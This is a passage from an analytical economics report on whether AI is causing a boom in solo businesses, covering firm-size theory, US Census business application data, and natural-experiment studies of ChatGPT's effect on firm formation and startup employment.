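Her employer can also use AI. If its support costs fall by three-quarters, as hers did, it spends $7,500 per consultant instead of $30,000. A firm that kept the $22,500 as profit would lose her. A firm that added all of it to her salary would pay her $142,500, only $2,500 less than she would make working alone. Support used to cost her $30,000 more than it cost the firm, and now it costs her $7,500 more. AI makes leaving more attractive only to the extent that it shrinks this gap, and a firm that could use its name or its records to earn an extra $2,500 from each consultant would cancel the remaining advantage of working alone.

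### Why large firms may grow

Zhao bases the case for one-person companies on the claim that coordination costs grow faster than a company does. If every pair of people had to coordinate, a company of 5 would have 10 pairs to manage and a company of 50 would have 1,225. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) describe this pattern in systems where the cost of integrating components grew with the square of their number. They argue that AI agents using shared protocols make this cost grow more slowly.

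This helps Zhao's argument less than it seems to. Companies already avoid most of those pairs by having a hierarchy, in which 50 people need only 49 reporting lines. A company with 5,000 employees can also use AI agents, and it has more to save because it spends far more on coordination than a freelancer does. If the difficulty of management limits the size of firms, as Coase and Rasmusen suggest, then AI that makes management easier lets them grow. For example, a head office whose AI reads every branch's sales records and complaints could make decisions it used to leave to branch managers.

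Large firms may also be able to keep knowledge that used to leave with their staff. Sundararajan, in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work*, thinks AI could spread skills so widely that millions of people become entrepreneurs. But he also says a company could train AI on its best salespeople's emails and phone calls, so that new hires can copy their methods. If one of those salespeople then left to work alone, she would have less to offer that her old employer lacked.

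AI does little to give a newcomer a reputation. It may make reputation more valuable, because clients can learn less about a sender from a polished proposal once anyone can produce one. Large companies also have customers and sales channels already. They can pay for projects that take years to earn anything, whereas a solo owner may have only her savings.

Large firms can also absorb legal liability more easily. Shahidi and colleagues note that people still dispute whether the person who delegated the work or the company that built the AI agent should pay when the agent causes harm. A large consultancy can spread the cost of one serious error over thousands of contracts, but the same error could bankrupt a consultant who works alone, unless her insurance covers it.

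Historical evidence also favors large firms. A paper summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) finds that the largest firms become more important as economies develop, both within countries over time and across countries. Lucas expected average firm size to grow as economies accumulated capital, but his prediction depended on machines being a fairly poor substitute for workers, which may not be true of AI. Medrano-Adán and colleagues point out that the balance between small and large firms has not followed a steady trend.

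### Who works alone when AI can act by itself?

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) built a model in which whether AI moves work from firms to one-person businesses depends on what AI knows and whether it can work autonomously. Each person in the model has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, the share of problems they can solve unaided. Each solved problem produces one unit of output. Workers attempt problems and take the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver", who spends all her time helping. Independent producers attempt problems without help.

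Each request takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time. Workers with knowledge *z* need help with a share 1 − *z* of their problems, so one solver can support *n* = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*)) of them. If workers can solve three-quarters of their problems and each request takes half the solver's time, she can support eight workers, who bring her two problems on average and so fill her time.

Without AI, the least knowledgeable people become workers and the most knowledgeable become solvers. People in between work independently, but only if help is hard enough to get. Ide and Talamàs focus on the case where help is easy to get and nobody works alone.

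They then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and are available to every firm. Autonomous AI can do a worker's job or a solver's. Non-autonomous AI can only give advice. To see the difference, suppose knowledge is evenly spread, a request takes half a unit of time, and AI can solve half of all problems. The model's equations then give these incomes, in units of output:

| Share of problems a person can solve | No AI | Autonomous AI | AI that only advises |
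|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 1.60 | 1.03 |

With autonomous AI, the expert in the bottom row stops helping people and directs four AI agents. With her help, they solve 90 percent of their problems and produce 3.6 units. Renting the agents costs 2 units, which leaves her 1.6. The top 23 percent of people do this, and another 8 percent, who know slightly more than the AI, work without any help. Nearly a third of people now have no human colleagues, whereas everyone had some before. The remaining workers lose income because the best experts no longer help them and AI competes with them.

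If AI can only give advice, experts still need people to do the routine work. In the model, the least knowledgeable 21 percent of people get help from AI instead of a human expert, and they gain the most. The model doesn't require them to share an employer, so they could run their own businesses too. Advisory AI thus makes solo work possible for people with little expertise, as autonomous AI does for experts. Ide and Talamàs expect most real systems to fall somewhere between advisory and autonomous.

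If autonomous AI instead knows as much as the human solvers did, it pushes some of them back into routine work, while the least knowledgeable people gain from cheap expert help. If AI mainly makes it easier for people to communicate, each solver can support a larger team, which favors large firms. Halving the time per request doubles the team from eight workers to sixteen.

Ide and Talamàs don't model who owns the business. An expert with four AI agents could be self-employed or one of a thousand such experts employed by a consultancy. They also assume firms have no fixed costs and equal access to AI, so the model leaves out most of the advantages of size. And they assume there is always more work than people and AI together can do, which rules out unemployment. When they drop that assumption and make computing power more plentiful than work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

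### What data could check

The theories make different predictions about earnings and firm size, so data can help to choose between them.

| If AI mainly... | Data should show | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| makes outside contracting cheaper | Companies buying more services from outsiders and employing fewer people for the same sales | Companies bringing more work in-house |
| replaces support staff | Solo work growing fastest in professions that used to need assistants, with owners' earnings holding up | Equal growth in trades that never needed assistants |
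| makes management easier | Larger firms, especially in industries that use AI heavily | Large firms losing share in those industries |
| does routine work autonomously | Experts' earnings rising and junior workers' falling | Junior workers gaining most |
| gives advice | The least skilled gaining most | Experts gaining most |

Early data on startups only partly fit the second row. *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares American startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI startups have 25 percent fewer employees, and their shares of entry-level workers and managers are each about 15 percent lower. Investors value the two groups about equally, so the AI startups are worth more per employee. But if a comparable startup had 20 employees, the AI startup would have 15, which is still far from a one-person business. The sample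 consists of startups with outside investors, who usually want a company to grow, so it would miss most people who use AI to work alone.

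## What do business registrations and surveys show since 2022?

Startups with outside investors are a small part of American business creation. Tax filings cover far more of it, including many people who formally set up a business to work alone. The Census Bureau counts these filings every month in its Business Formation Statistics, which are the basis for most claims that AI is causing a boom in one-person businesses.

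### From a tax form to a payroll

The counts are based on requests to the Internal Revenue Service for employer identification numbers. Applicants don't need to have employees, despite the number's name. In the Hoover Institution interview, Davis explained that a business must have the number to hire anyone legally. An owner without staff usually needs it to borrow or buy insurance in the business's name, or to set up a limited liability company. Most nonemployer businesses don't have one, so the statistics miss a lot of casual freelancing.

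The Census Bureau feeds details from the form, such as the industry and any plans to pay wages, into a statistical model that flags the applications most likely to lead to a payroll, known as high-propensity applications. A new restaurant would normally be flagged because it needs cooks and waiters, while a solo marketing consultancy would not. Researchers who study one-person businesses subtract the high-propensity applications from the total. The remainder still includes businesses that never open and a modest share that eventually hire.

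The US Census Bureau also forecasts how many of a month's applications will lead to a new business with a payroll within four quarters. Its *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* gives 501,609 seasonally adjusted applications for October 2026 and projects that 27,867 of them, or 5.6 percent, will become employer businesses. The other applicants could include a consultant who earns $200,000 a year working alone, a teacher who sells a few candles online, and someone who filled in the form and then lost interest, so they shouldn't all be counted as failures.

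Applications fell by 6.0 percent from September, but projected employer businesses fell by only 1.8 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from applicants who were unlikely to hire anyone.

### Applications since 2019

The annual totals rose, leveled off, then rose again. *Behind the Boom in Solopreneurship*, from the payroll software company Gusto, gives the 2024 figure, and PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* gives the 2025 figure. All the figures, including those for earlier years, come from Census Bureau data.

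| Period | Business applications |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.5 million |
| 2020 | 4.4 million |
| 2021 | 5.4 million |
| 2022 | 5.1 million |
| 2023 | 5.5 million |
| 2024 | 5.2 million |
| 2025 | 5.6 million |
| October 2026, at an annual rate | 6.0 million |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, yet Americans filed fewer business applications in 2024 than in 2023. The second step up began late in 2024. In October 2026, applications exceeded 500,000 for the seventh month in a row (Duprey, 2026, *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*).

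About two-thirds of the increase in business filings since 2019 had already happened by 2024. Even if AI caused all the growth after that, it would account for only about a third of the increase, unless it also kept filings in 2023 and 2024 higher than they would otherwise have been.

State records show a similar recent surge. Registered Agents Inc., which sells incorporation services, counts the documents filed with states to create companies. It found 2.9 million new companies from January to May 2026, the strongest start to a year on record, according to Marginal Revolution's *New Business Formation is Surging–Again* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Entity Filings Set September Record as Missouri Growth Leads* (2026) gives 562,579 filings for September. These records don't depend on the federal tax form, so a quirk in that form can't explain both increases. But a new company isn't always a new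 business, since a landlord who puts each of five houses into its own company adds five to the count.

### Faster growth in sectors that use AI

If AI makes it easier to work alone, solo applications should grow fastest where people can use AI most. Palagashvili, a labor economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, tested this in a study published in July 2026. She used a Census Bureau survey of businesses to choose an AI-exposed group with high AI use (professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance) and a comparison group with low AI use (construction and wholesale trade).

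She then counted the applications without a high-propensity flag. These had moved roughly in parallel in the exposed and comparison sectors since 2015, including during the pandemic boom, but began to diverge in 2024, most clearly in the second half of the year. From the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026, they rose by 26.8 percent in the exposed sectors and fell by 0.4 percent in the comparison sectors. High-propensity applications in the exposed sectors fell by 6.4 percent over the same period, so all the growth there came from businesses that looked unlikely to hire.

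The comparison group is narrow, with only two sectors. Construction is sensitive to interest rates, and higher American tariffs hurt many wholesalers in 2025. Interest rates or tariffs could have discouraged people from starting businesses in these sectors. But nearly all of the gap comes from growth in the exposed sectors, so weakness in the comparison group explains the gap only if something other than AI was increasing solo filings across the whole economy.

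Palagashvili also looked at the household survey, where solo self-employment in the ten occupations most exposed to AI was 20 percent higher in 2025 than in 2022 and 2023. It hardly changed in the ten least exposed occupations. This is useful support because people who report working for themselves are further toward self-employment than people who have only requested a tax number.

Palagashvili's main example is management analysts, the occupation closest to consulting. The share who were solo self-employed rose from 5.6 percent in 2022 and 2023 to 7.0 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while total employment in the occupation kept growing. She reads this as a sign that the occupation is reorganizing rather than losing work. But management analysts are well under 1 percent of American workers, so the survey probably reaches only a few hundred of them each month, and the answers of four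 or five people could account for the increase.

Palagashvili says her results are consistent with AI making independent work cheaper but cannot establish that it did. The household survey also doesn't show whether people chose to work alone or did so because companies had stopped hiring.

Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, reached similar conclusions from the same Census data. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* reports that applications from one-person firms have risen by more than 20 percent since early 2025, while those from likely employers have stayed largely flat. Industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services, accounted for nearly half of the growth in solo applications. The rest came from industries that use AI less, so a broader cause probably contributed too.

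In *The One-Person Business Boom* (Praissman and Normyle, 2026), Michael Normyle, who wrote the analysis, says he thinks the timing points to AI, because models that reason through problems and tools that write code on their own became available around early 2025. An owner could pay $200 a month for an AI subscription instead of hiring someone. By August 2026, he says, Americans were filing about 90,000 more applications a month than in early 2025. Still, he describes the trend as in its "early innings" and is cautious about drawing strong conclusions.

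The two analyses date the change differently. Palagashvili's groups started to separate in 2024, when AI coding tools were much weaker, while Normyle starts his count a year later. New AI products appear every few months, so almost any turning point will be close to a release that could be used to support the AI explanation.

Gusto's *The Economy Explained* (2026) reports that 60 percent of new owners surveyed had used AI to help start their businesses in 2025, double the rate two years earlier. Some of them would have started a business anyway and just used AI for the paperwork.

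### Are likely employers growing too?

Some analyses find that growth extends beyond solo businesses. The Bank of America Institute found that high-propensity applications were 15.1 percent higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Gusto found a smaller increase.

| Analysis | Period | Likely nonemployers | Likely employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palagashvili, AI-exposed sectors | Early 2024 to early 2026 | Up 26.8% | Down 6.4% |
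| Nasdaq, all sectors | Early 2025 to mid-2026 | Up more than 20% | Largely flat |
| Gusto, all sectors | Year to mid-2026 | Not separate (all applications up 15.6%) | Up 5.2% |
| Bank of America, all sectors | January 2025 to January 2026 | Not given | Up 15.1% |

Some of these differences arise because the sources cover different periods and sectors. Bank of America compares just two months, so an unusually weak January 2025 or strong January 2026 would change its result a lot. The fall Palagashvili reports covers only four sectors, and restaurants or clinics could have grown while consultancies did not.

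The high-propensity flag depends partly on industry, so an application can receive it without stating any plan to pay wages. *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) reports that applications that do state such a plan are below their 2019 level. The number of likely employers has probably grown somewhat over the past year, but more slowly than the number of solo businesses.

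### High earners and other countries

The most optimistic reading of the data comes from economists at Stripe, a payments company that profits when more people start small businesses. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, June 2026) argues that solo businesses are multiplying faster than businesses with employees, that more of them earn substantial revenue, and that AI is replacing help they once had to hire.

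Some of the growth in official counts of high-earning solo businesses across 2022 came only from a rule change. Until 2022, the Census Bureau assumed that any business with revenue above certain limits must have employees, and it reclassified solo businesses that passed them. It then raised the limits, and the number of high-revenue solo businesses in its counts jumped.

Stripe's count of solo owners with more than $1 million in annual revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, and that break doesn't affect it. But Tedeschi and colleagues say Stripe can't tell from its sign-ups which businesses have employees. And someone who resells goods at a small margin may earn little income from $1 million in revenue.

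They also report that, among all businesses that joined Stripe in 2025, the share that reached $1 million in total revenue within a year was about 30 percent higher than among those that joined in 2023, and about three times as high as among those that joined in 2019. Those ratios imply that the share grew by roughly 23 percent a year from 2019 to 2023 and 14 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The share was therefore rising well before businesses had good AI tools, and its growth has since slowed. The typical owner may not have benefited, since Carey (2026) reports in *Solo founding is at an all-time high* that median revenue fell among one group of solo startups.

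In Collison's 2026 conference talk *Indexing the economy*, Stripe's head of data, Emily Glassberg Sands, said that close to five million Americans now earn their living from solo businesses. That would be about 3 percent of American workers.

Business creation has also grown abroad. Tedeschi and colleagues report that new registrations have risen since 2017 by roughly 40 percent in Australia, 70 percent in Finland and 80 percent in France. They also find that growth sped up in 2025, which is more relevant here because 2017 was five years before ChatGPT. Marginal Revolution notes that much of the growth in France comes from micro-entrepreneurs, who use a simplified legal status for very small businesses. The status suits both side work and full-time work.

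Self-employment has fallen in the United Kingdom and Germany. Official UK surveys counted about 5 million self-employed people just before the pandemic and roughly 4.3 million in 2024, partly because stricter tax rules pushed some contractors onto payrolls. In Germany the number fell from about 4.5 million in the early 2010s to about 3.8 million in 2024. Workers in both countries had the same chatbots as Americans, so access to AI alone did not produce a wave of self-employment in the first two years. These figures end in 2024, so they don't show whether the 2025 acceleration reached either country.

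### Explanations other than AI

Axios reports that some of the increase appears to come from tax-reporting rules that pushed people already selling on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. A 2021 law lowered the threshold at which payment platforms must report sellers to the tax authorities from $20,000 and 200 sales a year to $600. The government delayed the change and set the threshold at $5,000 for 2024, but Congress restored the old rule in July 2025. If the stricter rule had been the main cause, applications should have dropped back afterwards, yet they were still above 500,000 a month in the fall of 2026. Most online sellers also count as retailers, which are not in Palagashvili's exposed group.

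The pandemic explains much more of the increase since 2019. Stores closed, people changed how they worked and shopped, and the Paycheck Protection Program offered loans to small businesses. Tedeschi and colleagues say that the program required little more than a tax number, which encouraged people to apply for tax numbers with no real business in mind. Earlier research found that business applications in 2020 shifted toward businesses unlikely to hire. But the program stopped taking loan applications in May 2021, and no comparable subsidy has replaced it, so it can't account for the growth that began in late 2024.

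Other government policies have encouraged solo work for longer. Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* lists the Affordable Care Act's health insurance exchanges, a tax deduction for business income and a simpler deduction for home offices. These policies help explain why solo business has grown since 2008, but they poorly explain why Palagashvili's two groups diverged, because all three were in place years earlier.

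Remote work is harder to rule out. Davis pointed out that the sectors most exposed to AI are often the ones where working from home grew most. A company that has learned to manage employees it rarely sees can more easily give the same work to a freelancer. Palagashvili agreed, and suggested that AI may be a second shock after remote work.

The timing makes remote work a somewhat less likely explanation, because it took off in 2020 and her two groups still moved together through 2023. But its effects could have been delayed. An accountant might have spent several years building up contacts from home before leaving her job, or quit when ordered back to the office. Comparing whole sectors can't separate these effects from those of AI.

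A weak job market could also raise solo applications. Normyle said that someone who has looked for work for a long time may start a business to earn at least some income. Hiring has slowed in several office professions, which are also the ones where AI is most useful.

Tedeschi and colleagues argue that fraud isn't behind the surge, because there is no subsidy worth cheating for, other countries have seen growth too, and new Stripe customers are reaching high revenue quickly. The Stripe data is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that exist only on paper never take payments through Stripe and so would not affect its averages. Noahpinion adds that AI makes fraud easier, because it can produce a fake company with a website and convincing reviews. Some of the extra filings could therefore be both fraudulent and a result of AI.

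Tax returns are a better test because they show which businesses had sales. Palagashvili says that in past data, applications without the high-propensity flag closely tracked the number of nonemployer businesses. That suggests most of the changes in applications reflected real activity. But the Census Bureau publishes the nonemployer count about three years late, so the figures for 2025 may not appear until 2028.

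### Side jobs and full-time owners

Many real businesses are side jobs. In Wink's example, a home health aide applies for a tax number to see private clients on weekends. Her application counts the same as one from a consultant who has quit her job.

Wink reports that solo filings have more than doubled since 2019, while the share of working Americans who are full-time business owners has stayed at about 6.1 percent. That share is lower than the one in ten who are self-employed in their main job, probably because it leaves out people who work part time.

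The flat share of full-time owners means that most of the new filings are side jobs or businesses that never got going, or that other owners are quitting as fast as new ones arrive. Normyle's figure of 90,000 extra applications a month comes to about 1.1 million a year. There are about 10 million full-time owners, so if each extra application had turned a wage earner into a full-time owner, and no more owners than usual had quit, the share would have risen from 6.1 to nearly 6.8 percent in a year.

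Palagashvili's results can still be right, because they concern only a few occupations. The United States has roughly a million management analysts, so a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the share working alone is about 14,000 people, or fewer than one in every 10,000 American workers.

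## Did AI cause the rise in new businesses?

Solo applications have grown fastest in the sectors that use AI most, but Palagashvili's comparison can't show that AI caused the growth. Several economists have looked for a causal effect by treating the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as a natural experiment, an event that researchers don't control but that affects some groups more than others. The release surprised nearly everyone, so people can't have started businesses early because they expected it. Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, comparing industries or places where AI is more useful with those where it is less useful.

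Other changes around the same time can distort these comparisons. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies were laying off staff, and China dropped most of its Covid controls a week after the release.

### Exposed industries in the United States

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) report one of the largest effects. They counted new single-location firms in narrowly defined industries from 2020 to 2024, using Data Axle, a commercial directory that draws on state registrations, phone and utility connections, and surveys. They measured each industry's exposure by how common the tasks people give to Claude are in that industry, based on Anthropic's data. More than half of the industries had no measurable exposure. After the release, the number of new firms grew by over 20 percent more in industries with above-median exposure than in the others.

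The extra firms were small. The number of new firms that started larger than was typical for their industry did not change. In a separate sample from Crunchbase, a startup database that investors use, startups in exposed fields began with nearly 25 percent fewer employees than they otherwise would have. The average was 4.6 employees, so the drop was about one person per startup. One-employee startups also became more common in these fields.

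Bena and colleagues got a much smaller result from the Census Bureau's business applications, which rose 3.8 percent more in exposed sectors than in less exposed ones. If exposed sectors accounted for half of the roughly 425,000 applications Americans filed each month in 2022, the difference would be about 8,000 applications a month. The data end in April 2025, before most of the recent surge.

The exposure measure uses Claude conversations from December 2024, two years after the event. If investors had invested heavily in software startups for some other reason, those startups' programmers would have used Claude heavily, and software would have looked exposed because it was booming. Two other exposure indices rank the industries in a similar order, so this is less of a worry.

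Among startups founded in 2023 or later whose websites gave enough information, 43 percent offered products that depend on generative AI. ChatGPT may well have caused those firms to exist by giving them something to sell, but that is different from letting an accountant or a designer work without a staff.

A University of Chicago dissertation, *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), uses a measure closer to the second idea. Its "AI Assistance Score" estimates how much AI can help with the early tasks of starting a business in each industry. Language models produced the scores from entrepreneurship handbooks, business guides and case studies, and the author checked them against a survey of 582 new American entrepreneurs. Firm formation rose by over 10 percent in industries where AI could help more. Marchesi and Tang's *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*,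 a project from the university's business school, also found a significant increase, using data through the third quarter of 2023.

The dissertation attributes the increase to cheaper experimentation, because the increase was concentrated in industries where founders need to try things out. A founder who can build a rough version of a product in a weekend risks less by testing it. The new firms were also more likely to survive and grew faster, although none could have been more than about three and a half years old. The scores are the weak point, because a language model may have read about industries where people were already using AI to start companies and rated those industries highly for that reason.

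### Timing and remote work

In *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, Gallacher (2026) tracked Census business applications in 19 broad sectors through March 2026, using Felten, Raj and Seamans's index of AI exposure. The sectors' scores run from −2 for agriculture to 2 for finance. Each additional point was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications since October 2022. Applications grew by 46 percent in professional services, which scored 1.7, and by 7 percent in construction, which scored −1.1. But they also grew by only 7 percent in finance, the most exposed sector. According to the fitted line, applications in a sector with a score of zero would have grown by 13 percent.

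A lasting link between exposure and applications appeared only in May 2024, well after ChatGPT's release, though a brief one had appeared in early 2023 and faded. Over the whole period after the release, the average effect was about 5 percent per point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gallacher suggests that AI systems became much more useful to founders once they could carry out several steps on their own. That may be right, but the delay weakens the natural experiment. A surprise release helps identify a cause when the response follows quickly, and by mid-2024 a lot else had changed.

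Davis's concern about remote work also looks more serious in these data. Across the 19 sectors, AI exposure and the share of jobs that people can do from home are nearly the same variable, with a correlation of 0.91. Gallacher also split the economy into 82 narrower industries. Without a control for remote work, each point of AI exposure went with about 16 percentage points more growth. With the control, the estimate fell to −7, which is indistinguishable from zero, while remote work remained a strong predictor of growth.

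Gallacher argues that the control removes too much, because computer work is both easy to do from home and easy for AI to help with. If so, more months of industry data won't show whether AI caused the rise. Researchers would need to find people who can work from home but have little use for AI, or the reverse.

### Chinese neighborhoods with AI patents

Comparing places avoids some of these problems. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) mapped every firm that registered in China from 2021 to 2024 onto a grid of about 166,000 hexagons, each roughly five square kilometers. They classed a hexagon as AI-intensive if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, because they expected places with AI expertise to adopt the new tools sooner. They compared hexagons within the same city, so a subsidy or slump that affected the whole city equally would not distort the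 result.

After ChatGPT's release, AI-intensive hexagons each gained about five more new firms per quarter than other hexagons. With about 10,000 AI-intensive hexagons, that comes to 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0 percent of all new firms in China.

*AI as Cofounder* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides by the same economists, puts total registrations at 12.8 million and breaks the result down by firm size and industry. AI-intensive hexagons gained 7.7 more small firms per quarter and 3.1 fewer large ones. "Small" here means registered capital under 1 million yuan (about $140,000), regardless of staff numbers. Retail and business services grew most. Software and IT services showed no detectable increase, which is odd if AI was the cause, because writing code is one of AI's strengths.

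The slides also describe founding teams as leaner, but the change is tiny. The average new firm had about two executives, and that number fell by 0.016, or about one fewer executive for every 60 firms.

In *AI as "Co-founder"*, a set of comments on the study, Hui Chen (2026) suggested that AI patents might simply mark local innovation hubs, which could have grown for other reasons. Cai and colleagues had tested this by looking at hexagons with many other kinds of patents. The effect there was nearly 90 percent smaller and not statistically significant. Chen replied that only 6 percent of hexagons had an AI patent, so the test should use an equally select group of hexagons.

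Another difficulty is that the study measures growth in numbers of firms, not percentages. Suppose a busy business district normally gets 50 new firms a quarter and a quiet suburb gets 5. If registrations rise by 10 percent everywhere when Covid controls end, the district gains 5 firms and the suburb half a firm, so comparing the two would show an "effect" of 4.5 firms even if AI had no effect. Cai and colleagues got similar results when they matched AI-intensive hexagons with others nearby, which partly addresses this problem if the matched places were equally busy.

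The shift from large firms to small ones may partly reflect a change in the law. Since July 2024, China has required the owners of new limited companies to pay in their registered capital within five years, which gives them a reason to register less. Chen estimated very roughly that total new registered capital fell by 1.2 trillion yuan a year, and asked whether AI was replacing ambitious startups with marginal ones. But the figures would look the same if owners were starting the same kinds of businesses and registering less capital for them.

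### Did new startups replace the lost jobs?

A count of new firms doesn't show whether they make up for jobs that AI removes elsewhere. The closest direct test is *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which used LinkedIn employment histories to study 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. For each startup's staff just before ChatGPT came out, it estimated the share of their tasks that generative AI could do.

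A startup with typical AI exposure (about 40 percent of tasks) ended up with 3.1 percent fewer employees than it would have had with none. Most of the reduction was among junior staff and people in hands-on roles. Hiring hardly changed, but more people left. For every 100 people who would normally have left a fully exposed startup, 25 more left. About 11 more people than usual went at least six months without a job, and 21 more moved to lower-paying jobs, though some people may be in both groups. The pay figures are estimates from job titles, employers and locations. Only one or two more people left to found a company, which is indistinguishable from zero.

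Employment began to fall in the first quarter after the release, which is fast given that few companies had yet worked the chatbot into their operations. The fall also coincided with that winter's technology layoffs. But Gupta and colleagues still found a fall when they excluded technology industries, technology occupations, or startups with venture capital, so the layoffs probably don't explain all of it.

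To see whether new startups offset these losses, the researchers divided the country into 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state, such as education software in Ohio. They then compared markets with above-median exposure to the rest, from mid-2021 to February 2025. The exposed markets gained about 6 percent more new startups. Total startup employment fell by 0.6 percent, which was not statistically significant. From this, they concluded that new firms largely offset the losses.

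The paper's estimates can be turned into jobs for an average market. The last row is the difference between the other two.

| Startup employees in an average market | Before ChatGPT | Change in exposed markets | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups in their first year | 5.0 | Up 5.6% | +0.3 |
| All startups | 65.5 | Down 0.6% | −0.4 |
| Older startups (implied) | 60.5 | Down 1.1% | −0.7 |

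On these figures, new startups replaced a little over two-fifths of the jobs that older ones lost. That share is probably too low, because a startup founded after ChatGPT's release is counted as "older" once it turns one, along with all its jobs. The estimate is also very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in total employment runs from a fall of 2.0 percent to a rise of 0.9 percent, so the data are consistent with new startups replacing almost none of the lost jobs, all of them, or more than were lost.

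Another result in the paper points to a larger loss. The average startup in exposed markets became about 4 percent smaller, while the number of startups rose by only 1 percent. Together, these changes would normally reduce employment by between 3 and 4 percent. But the calculation of average size counts a market with three startups about as much as one with 300, so the shrinkage may have been worst in small markets.

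Even if new jobs fully offset the lost ones, the people who lost jobs would not necessarily be the ones hired. Exposed markets shifted toward managers and senior staff, so a laid-off junior analyst and a newly hired product manager would cancel out in the total. The databases cover startups that might attract investors, so they would not include a bank laying off 1,000 people, or one of those people starting a bookkeeping business for local shops. Job losses that were equally large in every market would not show up either.

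Bena and colleagues used Census payroll data to look for the same offset across a much wider range of employers. In exposed industries, employment at firms less than two years old rose by 7.4 percent and average pay at those firms rose by about 5 percent, while employment at older firms showed no significant change. The researchers conclude that new firms created jobs on balance.

A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out job losses at older firms large enough to cancel the gain at young ones. Suppose firms under two years old employ 4 percent of an industry's workers, which is roughly the American average. In an industry with 10,000 workers, a 7.4 percent increase adds about 30 jobs to the 400 at young firms. A fall of just 0.3 percent among the other 9,600 workers would cancel that gain, and a change that small is very hard to detect.

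### More solo products, but fewer at the top

Unlike these two job studies, *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) separates people who work alone from teams. It uses 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products and visitors vote on them. Each launch lists its makers. Launches rose by 40 percent from 2022 to 2023, and by 2025 solo launches had grown nearly 90 percent more than team launches. The solo share rose most in fields where teams used to be common, such as financial technology, which suggests that AI replaced some of what a cofounder used to do.

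Teams could use ChatGPT too, so they can't serve as a comparison group unaffected by it. The 90 percent figure measures how much more solo launches grew than team launches, not how many launches AI caused.

Teams gained on solo founders in the daily top ten, where their share of places rose from 50 percent before ChatGPT to 53 percent afterwards. Most of the gain went to teams of more than three people. Larger teams can ask more friends and colleagues to vote for them, but they could do that before 2022 too, so it doesn't easily explain why their share grew. Teams' share of all ranked products fell by only two percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with such rapid solo growth unless the rankings leave out many solo launches.

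Most solo products also looked like brief experiments. About 97 percent had no further release on Product Hunt within a year, up from 95 percent before ChatGPT. Not all of these necessarily failed, since a developer can improve an app without announcing it there again. But a person who posts four apps in a year and abandons them all counts as four launches, even though none of the apps provides anyone with a living.

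### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it counts | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues | New US firms in a business directory | Narrow industries, more and less exposed | Over 20% more |
| Bena and colleagues | US business applications | Broad sectors, more and less exposed | 3.8% more |
| *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* | New US firms | Industries where AI helps founders more and less | Over 10% more |
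| Gallacher | US business applications | Broad sectors, by exposure score | 15 points more growth per point of exposure |
| Cai and colleagues | Chinese company registrations | Areas with and without AI patents | 6.0% of national total |
| Gupta and colleagues | New US startups in investor databases | Industry-state markets, more and less exposed | About 6% more |
| Kim and colleagues | Product launches on one website | Solo founders and teams | Nearly 90% more solo growth |

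Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts and how finely it divides the economy. Bena and colleagues got both 20 percent and 3.8 percent with the same exposure data. The smaller figure comes from broad Census sectors, such as professional services, which includes both software consultants and veterinarians. Mixing exposed and unexposed work would make any effect of AI look smaller.

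Some of the remaining difference comes from the dates. Gallacher's 15 points come from comparing October 2022 with March 2026, when applications were surging, while the 3.8 percent is an average over a period that ended a year earlier. The average effect in Gallacher's data is about 5 percent per point of exposure, which is much closer to 3.8 percent.

The Chinese figure differs from the others because it is the extra firms as a share of all new firms in the country, including those in the 94 percent of hexagons without AI patents. The proportional increase within the AI-intensive hexagons must therefore have been larger.

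The studies of American industries and startups use different measures of AI exposure and different records of new firms, and all find more new businesses where AI is more useful. AI therefore probably caused some of the increase. How much is still unknown, because remote work could explain part of each estimate that compares industries, and every study measures a difference between groups, not the national total.

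The studies also don't record how much profit the owners make or whether they live on it. The 5 percent rise in pay that Bena and colleagues found is for employees, so it doesn't measure the income of owners who work without employees.

Two of the studies follow people from one job to the next and suggest that the new founders and the laid-off workers were mostly different people. Bena and colleagues found that founders in exposed industries tended to come from companies that were still hiring, and did not appear to take a pay cut when they left. The people who lost jobs at the startups in Gupta and colleagues' data more often went without work or took a lower-paying job. But both studies rely on LinkedIn profiles, where people may not list a little freelance work done between jobs.

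## Has AI reduced employment so far?

Gupta and colleagues found job losses at startups with outside investors, but these startups employ few Americans, so the losses could be real without affecting national totals. Studies of the whole economy have mostly found no clear effect of AI on employment. The evidence of harm is stronger for people in their early twenties trying to enter occupations where AI is useful, but economists disagree about how much of that harm AI caused.

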